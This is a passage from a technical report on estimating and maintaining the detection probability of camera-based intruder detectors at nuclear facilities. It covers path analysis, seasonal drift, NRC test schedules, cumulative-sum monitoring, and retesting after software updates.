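For each draw, the analyst therefore needs a PD for each condition, and has to calculate PI separately in each before averaging. The results should also show the distribution for difficult conditions separately. If 30 of 60 crossings were detected in those conditions, PI there lies between about 0.67 and 0.81 with 90% probability, assuming that the cameras miss independently within those conditions.

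Byrum and colleagues distinguish randomness in the world from lack of knowledge, and give the weather at the time of an attack as an example of randomness. This is reasonable if the adversary cannot wait for favorable weather. They also reject averaging results across attack scenarios, because adversaries can choose the scenario that suits them best. The same reasoning applies to the weather when the defined threat allows adversaries time to wait.

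### What stochastic path studies sample

Several groups have replaced EASI's single values with distributions. *A Probabilistic Expression for Physical Protection Performance* (Terao and Suzuki, 2014) uses distributions for detection, communication and timely response, and obtains a distribution of PI from 5,000 trials. *MAPPS* presents a tool that extends random sampling to many paths and finds the most vulnerable one. *The development of EASI-based multi-path analysis code for nuclear security system* (Andiwijayakusuma, Setiadipura and colleagues, 2022) adds variability to EASI's fixed values for detection and communication.

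In the largest of these studies, *Stochastic, multi-path vulnerability assessment of a physical protection system*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2026) ran 100,000 simulations with five adversary strategies, from random movement to full knowledge of the most vulnerable path. They let the critical detection point move from run to run as detection, communication and response times varied, which produced a wider spread of PI than a fixed point did. The results were especially sensitive to insiders and to variation in the guards' response. They criticise EASI for fixing the critical detection point, but this applies more to the simplified method than to Bennett and Sasser's formula, which already gives partial credit to late alarms.

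The abstract of the 2026 study mentions no correlation between sensors. In an earlier paper on the same approach, *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath sampled a PD for each protection layer and described no link between the layers. For a hypothetical facility without an insider, the average PI was 0.86 for an adversary who moved at random and 0.83 for one who knew the most vulnerable path, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.06. Normal, Poisson and uniform distributions of PD gave almost the same averages.

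The formula helps explain that agreement. Each sensor's PD appears at most once in any term, so if the PDs vary independently, the average PI on a fixed path depends only on their averages. Independent sampling widens the distribution of PI but leaves its mean at the value EASI would give. Even with 100,000 runs, it cannot show the effect of a shared model. To include that effect, a study would have to draw the condition first in each run, then change the PD of every sensor it affects.

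### What to record beside each PD

Bennett and Sasser warned users of EASI that a detection probability has to suit the environment, the facility's operations and the expected threat. The formula accepts any number between 0 and 1, so the data library needs to hold the information that an analyst would use to check this. Byrum and colleagues' example tables list each value with its protection layer and its source, such as a performance test, a handbook or an expert's judgement. A learned detector needs a longer entry. For the cameras on the Eastmere route, it might be:

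| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| PD | 0.967 for the sensor's alarm only, without assessment |
| Conditions | Walking, running and crawling; day and floodlit night; dry or raining; no fog or lying snow |
| Trials | 290 detections in 300 crossings by 30 people on 12 days; lower bound 0.944 if crossings are independent |
| Software version | Hash of the weights, threshold, tracking rule, frame rate and server load |
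| Sensors sharing the model | Outer and inner cameras; both missed the same intruder in 4 of 300 runs |
| Worst condition found | Heavy rain at night, 5% of the year: 30 detections in 60 separate crossings |

Recording the software version also helps prevent analysts from combining results that should be kept separate. Byrum and colleagues suggest that a site could weight the current year's tests at 60% and the previous year's at 40%. This is a sensible way to follow a trend for a microwave link. But if a supplier replaced a camera's model weights between the two years, the result would be an average of two different detectors, only one of which is still in use.

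The analyst can use the entry for sensors that share the model to see where average miss probabilities should not be multiplied. The analyst can also run the path analysis again with the PDs from the worst condition, and use the number of crossings tested in that condition to judge how uncertain the result is. If testers have not looked for a worst condition, they should record that in the entry, because an analyst could take a blank to mean that the detector has no weak conditions.

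## Keeping the estimate valid after deployment

If the assessor at Eastmere finished the trials in May, the PD in the data library applies to the cameras, yard and software as they were that spring, but analysts may use it for years. Drift is a change in a detector's performance caused by changes to the scene, camera or software since the test. It can make a PD wrong even though every part still appears to work.

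### What changes after the trials

Some causes of drift act slowly, such as dirt building up on a lens over several weeks, plants growing into the view, or shadows lengthening as winter approaches. Others act at once, as when a contractor knocks a bracket or an electrician fits new floodlights. *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System* (2024), a simulation study of software that reads traffic signs, treats illumination, weather, seasons and the camera as separate sources of drift. At a guarded site, people also cause drift by adjusting thresholds and installing updates.

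A small movement of the camera can lower the detection probability. If the bracket turns by one degree, the picture shifts sideways by about a metre at a distance of 60 metres. If that shift cut a metre off the 9-metre strip at Eastmere, a runner would appear in 16 frames instead of 18, but the rule would still require ten high scores. A technician can find such a movement by comparing the current picture with one saved during the trials.

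Threshold changes are harder to notice because they look like an improvement. When the assessor at Eastmere replayed crossings with the threshold raised from 0.6 to 0.8, nuisance alarms almost disappeared, but the sensor also missed many more crossings. Operators would notice the drop in alarms but not the extra misses. The site should therefore require a second person to approve any threshold change, and should log the date and reason.

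Causes also differ in how many cameras they affect. Dirt usually affects one camera at a time. A change of season affects all the outdoor cameras over the same few weeks, and a single night's software update can reach every camera that runs the model.

### A thermal camera from winter to summer

Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, in *Seasons in Drift* (2021), measured drift on a fixed thermal camera at the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. They kept two minutes of video from every half-hour between January and August, along with weather records. They trained two widely used networks, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to find people, using 100 images from February, and tested them on 100 images each from January, April and August. For a second version of each network, they added training images from one week in March.

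The scores are average precision, so 1 would be perfect:

| Network and training images | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, February | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| YOLOv5, February and March | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Faster R-CNN, February | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Faster R-CNN, February and March | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Between January and April, the February version's score fell by 39% for YOLOv5 and 60% for Faster R-CNN. One likely reason is that the contrast in thermal images can reverse between seasons, so people look brighter than the background in one season and darker in another.

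Retraining helped in every month, but adding the March images also doubled the training data. Scores rose even for January, whose images already resembled February's, so some of the gain probably came from having more images rather than newer ones.

Nikolov and colleagues conclude that more varied training data reduces drift, and it did for most of the image-reconstruction networks they tested. But both people detectors scored slightly higher in all three months when trained on 100 images from a single day than on 100 from the whole of February. With only 100 test images a month, such small differences could be due to chance.

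Among the weather variables, temperature and humidity had the strongest links with performance, but the links were too weak for weather readings to replace testing. The correlation between temperature and YOLOv5's score on individual images was 0.26, so temperature accounted for about 7% of the variation. Faster R-CNN did worst in April, when humidity averaged 97%, not in August, the warmest month.

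The camera never moved and the software never changed, so the study shows that a test in one season can be poor evidence of performance in another. But its figures don't show how far PD would fall at Eastmere, because they are scores for single images, and a network trained on 100 images probably drifts more than a product trained on many thousands.

### The NRC's two test schedules

The NRC's 1997 guide describes two acceptable schedules for testing a perimeter sensor after installation. Under Option I, someone walks through every segment at least once every seven days, which a guard can do on a normal patrol. The NRC wants the tests spread over the week and their order varied. Every walk should produce an alarm, and the plant has to correct and document any failure. The plant also runs the 30-crossing performance test at least every six months.

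Option II replaces the simple weekly walk with one deliberately difficult crossing. Testers cross at the weakest spot, as in the 30-crossing test, and over the year they use all the movements that apply. A segment with 50 detections in 52 weeks needs no further performance test that year. If it has three or more misses, the plant has to discard the accumulated results and start counting again. The year's testing must not end on a miss, and a repair or outage still requires the full performance test. Horowitz lists both options for testing DMA after installation.

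The lower bound of 0.88 from 50 detections in 52 is slightly below the design goal of 0.90. The chance of passing depends on the true PD:

| True PD | Chance of at least 50 detections in 52 | Average wait for the third miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 91% | 150 weeks |
| 0.95 | 51% | 60 weeks |
| 0.90 | 10% | 30 weeks |
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 15 weeks |

Option II works reasonably well as a yearly examination. A sensor with a PD of 0.95 passes about half the time, compared with 21% if the test requires 30 detections out of 30. But Option II is slow to warn of a drop in PD. If PD fell to 0.80 just after a count began, the third miss would take 15 weeks on average, with an 8% chance of taking more than 26 weeks.

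Option I can be slow too. Suppose PD for crawlers falls to 0.80 while guards who walk through the zone still set off the alarm 99% of the time. The weekly walks would almost never reveal the change, but the next performance test probably would if it included enough crawls. If the change happened at a random time, that test would be 13 weeks away on average and never more than 26. Neither option is clearly faster at detecting a fall to 0.80. Option II is better for a fall to 0.50 that affects the weekly crossings, because the third miss comes after six weeks on average.

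A year's total can also hide a month of poor detection. A camera with a PD of 0.98 for 48 weeks and 0.60 for the other four would still pass Option II about half the time. An adversary who could wait for those four weeks would face a PD of 0.60.

The crossings can be counted together only if the sensor stays the same, which is the more serious difficulty for a learned detector. If a supplier issues new weights every quarter, the 52 crossings cover four versions with 13 crossings each. Even 13 detections out of 13 give a lower bound of only 0.79. The site should start a new count whenever the weights change, even though frequent updates may mean that no version is tested for a full year.

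American rules may become less specific about such schedules. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes revising the security regulations. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules*, the change would replace prescriptive requirements with a performance-based framework. The 13 documents in the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), released with the proposal, do not include the guide to perimeter sensors. Under a performance-based rule, a plant would have more freedom to design its own monitoring but would have to justify it.

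### Faster warnings from the same crossings

A cumulative-sum chart uses the order of the results as well as their total. It keeps a running score that starts at zero and never goes below it. At Eastmere, each miss could add nine points and each detection could subtract one, with an investigation when the score reaches 18. Two misses in a row would trigger an investigation, while the effect of an isolated miss would disappear after nine detections.

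The points, 9 for a miss and −1 for a detection, come from the same comparison of probabilities as Wald's sequential test. If PD has fallen from 0.96 to 0.80, a miss is five times as probable as before (0.20/0.04) and a detection is 0.83 times as probable (0.80/0.96). The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.61 and −0.18, which are in nearly the same proportion as 9 and −1. The score tends to climb only when more than one crossing in ten is a miss.

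At a PD of 0.80, the chart signals after 16 crossings on average, about when the third miss occurs, but it raises far fewer false alarms. At a PD of 0.98, it signals once in about 1,600 crossings, whereas the third miss occurs after an average of 150.

The site needs more crossings to get a faster warning. One crossing a day on each camera would shorten the average wait at a PD of 0.80 from 16 weeks to 16 days. If Eastmere had 30 cameras, each with a PD of 0.98, the site would then have about one false signal every 53 days, which a small team could investigate. At a PD of 0.96, it would have one every 11 days, so the assessor would have to raise the limit above 18. The assessor should set the limit from the camera's measured PD and use simulation to check how often it would produce false signals.

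A site can quickly detect a change that affects every camera, without any extra crossings, by adding together the weekly test results from all of them. Thirty cameras with one test each provide 30 crossings a week. At a PD of 0.98, three or more misses would occur in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If an update lowered PD to 0.80 on all 30 cameras, three or more misses would occur in 96% of weeks. The site would probably know within a week, whereas it would take months to detect the drop from separate counts for each camera.

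The combined count is of little use for detecting a dirty lens on one camera, so a site needs both combined and per-camera counts. No chart can show a change in detection under conditions that testers don't try. If a guard makes every crossing at walking pace in daylight, the score can stay at zero while PD for crawlers at night falls sharply. The weekly plan has to rotate through the movements, clothing and light in the specification, and include the hardest ones more often.

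### Checks that need no test crossings

Several other checks can run every day. They are cheaper than crossings, but each measures something other than PD.

A fixed target is an object that the detector should respond to in the same way each time, such as a mannequin that a motor raises in view of the camera for a few seconds. The detector's score for the target is more informative than whether it triggers an alarm. Suppose the mannequin normally scores 0.82, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.04. A score of 0.70 would still be above the alarm threshold of 0.6, but it is three standard deviations below normal and a good reason to inspect the lens. Fixed features of the scene, such as the corner of a building, can similarly show whether the camera has moved or lost focus.

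The target tests only one place, one posture and one appearance, so it may not reveal a problem elsewhere, such as a bush that has grown into a corner of the view. After an update, testers also have to measure the target's normal score again and repeat the matched crossings with a person.

A site can estimate the camera's detection probability from people who cross the zone for ordinary reasons, using a fence sensor for comparison. Whenever the fence sensor alarms and an operator confirms that a person caused the alarm, the site checks whether the camera alarmed too. This takes almost no extra work and tests the camera in whatever weather occurs. It leaves out anyone the fence sensor missed, so the estimate is too high if the two sensors tend to miss the same people.

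In the 400 runs past two cameras at Eastmere, camera A detected 384 people, or 96%. An assessor who knew only about the 382 people camera B detected would have counted 372 detections by camera A, or 97.4%. This error would have led the assessor to underestimate camera A's miss rate by about a third. Two cameras with the same weights are the worst pair for this purpose, because an update could give both the same new weakness without lowering their agreement.

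Estimates from unlabelled video need neither testers nor a second sensor. Nikolov and colleagues trained a network to reproduce images from February, then recorded the size of its errors on later images. A second program combined those errors with temperature, humidity and whether it was day or night to look for days unlike February. They chose the week for retraining by finding the first seven-day run with many unusual images, which began on 5 March.

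That method detects a change in the images, which may or may not affect PD. In the Aalborg tests, the reproduction errors were strongly correlated with the performance of every other network except Faster R-CNN, the detector whose performance fell the most. A site could also monitor the detector's own scores, for instance by counting how many people produce only ten or eleven high-scoring frames. A rise in these narrow detections is a useful warning, but the count misses people who never get a high score. Drift can also change how reliable the scores are, so an accuracy estimate based on them may stay high while PD falls.

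Every site already has a nuisance alarm rate, but a stable rate does not show that PD is stable. Suppose a film of dirt lowers all scores from the yard camera by 0.2. This has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, so PD falls from 91% to 75%, and nuisance alarms should fall from 0.9 to 0.1 a day if the number of disturbances stays the same. But if the dirt builds up in autumn, when blowing leaves cause nine times as many disturbances, the rate stays at 0.9 a day despite the lower PD.

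A sudden absence of alarms is more informative. If alarms occur at random times and average 0.9 a day, a week without any would happen by chance only about once in 500 weeks. Someone should check the camera after such a week.

### A software update as a new sensor

An assessor should count a detector's weights as a major component, because they determine what it can recognise. The NRC's 2023 draft defines specification testing as testing that follows the replacement of any major component, so new weights call for this testing. A plant that reads the American guidance literally might still decide that no performance test is due, because the wording fits hardware better than software. New weights are not obviously a repair, and they can arrive over a network while the cameras keep running.

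It is safest to assume that an update creates a new sensor with no PD until the supplier or the site shows otherwise. The strongest evidence is that the hash of the weights is unchanged and that the new version gives every box the same score as the old version when engineers replay recorded video through it. A security patch for the server's operating system might meet this standard. If it does, the site only has to check that the server still processes ten frames a second and that alarms reach the alarm station, so it can install urgent patches without waiting weeks for a field trial. Suppliers should deliver such patches separately from new weights.

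If the scores differ, engineers should next replay a regression set, a fixed collection of recorded crossings used to test each new version. The total number of detections is the least useful result. Suppose the old version detects 290 of 300 crossings and the new one detects 292, gaining eight that the old one missed but missing six that it detected. If five of those six were people crawling at night, and the set has only 25 such crossings, detection of night crawlers may have fallen by 20 percentage points while the total improved. The assessor should set limits for each movement and condition before the replay, and someone should watch the video of every new miss.

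The regression set becomes less reliable as engineers tune the software to it, so the site should add new crossings every season and withhold some of them from the engineers. The set also cannot reveal faults outside the detector, such as a new version dropping frames when all 30 cameras are busy.

A version that passes the replay still needs crossings in the field. For a reduced retest, testers could make 30 crossings at the weakest known spot, in the most difficult conditions they can get, and two at each of the 30 cameras. If all 60 crossings in the second group produced alarms, the lower bound on the average PD would be 0.95, assuming independence. Two detections are very weak evidence about any one camera, because a camera whose PD had dropped to 0.50 would still detect both people a quarter of the time. This part of the retest is therefore a check for gross installation faults.

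The site can rely on the reduced retest to put a new version into service only if the replay showed no loss in any condition. Otherwise, it should repeat the full trial for the affected conditions. Results from the old version can still help the site decide where to test, but it should not use them to calculate the new version's confidence bound.

Staged release limits the damage from a fault that all these tests have missed. The site first runs the new version silently while the old version still raises the alarms. It then updates some of the cameras, leaving at least one camera with the old version on every route, and waits before updating the rest. Suppose a faulty update lowers PD to 0.50, and an intruder passes two cameras that each had a PD of 0.9655. If both have the update, the chance that at least one alarms is 0.75 if they miss independently and 0.50 if they miss the same people.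 If only one has it, the chance is at least 0.9655, whatever the dependence between them. The protection is weaker if the old version is on the inner camera, because its alarm may come too late.

A two-week staged release will reveal crashes, overloaded servers and a jump in nuisance alarms, but it is unlikely to reveal a weakness that appears only in snow. The regression set therefore has to cover the seasons the release misses.

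To roll back to the previous version, the site needs a copy of the old weights with their threshold, tracking rule and other settings, because old weights with a new threshold are an untested combination. The site should rehearse the rollback and decide in advance who can order it at night. Afterward, the old PD applies again if the hash and settings match the test record and the scene has not changed in the meantime. A few test crossings confirm that the alarms are working.

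An insider could also use an update to tamper with the sensor. At facilities with the most sensitive categories of nuclear material, American rules require at least two trained people to carry out repairs as a team. In its draft, the NRC adds that each should be able to recognise tampering by the other. A site can apply the same rule to new weights, with one person installing the file and the other checking its hash.

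### When to retest and when to withdraw credit

An assessment gives a sensor credit when it uses the sensor's PD to calculate the probability of interruption. The site should decide in advance which events suspend that credit, because the decision is harder once a camera has failed and withdrawing credit would mean paying for extra guards. For Eastmere, the list might be:

| Event | Retest | Credit in the meantime |
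|---|---|---|
| Someone cleans the lens without moving the camera | Fixed target and one crossing | Unchanged |
| Someone moves, refocuses or replaces the camera | Matched crossings, then 30 at the weakest spot | None for that camera |
| New floodlights, a new building or overgrown plants | Crossings in the affected area and light | None in the affected conditions |
| Someone raises the threshold | Replay, then 30 new crossings | Lower bound from the replay |
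| New weights or a new tracking rule | Regression set, then field retest | None for cameras with the new version |
| Chart reaches its limit | Inspection, then 30 crossings | None until someone finds the cause |
| First winter or summer after the trials | Crossings in the new conditions | None for conditions outside the trials |

In its draft, the NRC suggests that a plant's corrective action programme should cover sensors that repeatedly miss the design goal, for example in more than three test sequences in a row. That example concerns formal follow-up, and the site should stop relying on the sensor sooner. After an update, four failed sequences could take weeks, and every camera with the same weights might have the same fault during that time.

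Withdrawing credit can change the assessment drastically when cameras share a model. On the Eastmere route with two cameras and a microwave link, PI was 0.938 in the two-condition model. Without credit for the outer camera, it is 0.78. If the new weights are the problem, both cameras lose credit and PI falls to 0.27, because the link's alarms usually come too late for the guards. An analyst can work out these figures before an update, so that the site knows how many guards it may need that night.

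American rules require temporary measures to provide protection equivalent to what the degraded equipment provided. In its draft, the NRC gives the example of a measure with a design goal of 90% detection at 95% confidence. Such a measure may not be equivalent if the sensor was better. Suppose a guard replaces both cameras, stands at the outer one and detects 90% of intruders, with the same 0.95 chance of a timely response. PI rises from 0.27 to 0.88, still below the original 0.938.

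A rollback is usually the best temporary measure after a bad update, because it restores a version with a known PD within minutes. For a fault in one camera, the site can post a guard, send patrols more often or bring in a portable sensor of a different type. If the detector is weak only in certain conditions, the site can withdraw credit for it only in those conditions, for instance by posting guards whenever a visibility sensor reads below a set distance.

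Guards need as much scrutiny as the sensor they replace. The NRC advises plants that use fixed guard posts to consider how darkness, rain, fog and snow reduce what a guard can see. Fog limits a guard's view much as it limits a camera's, so a microwave link or more frequent patrols may be a better substitute for a camera in fog.
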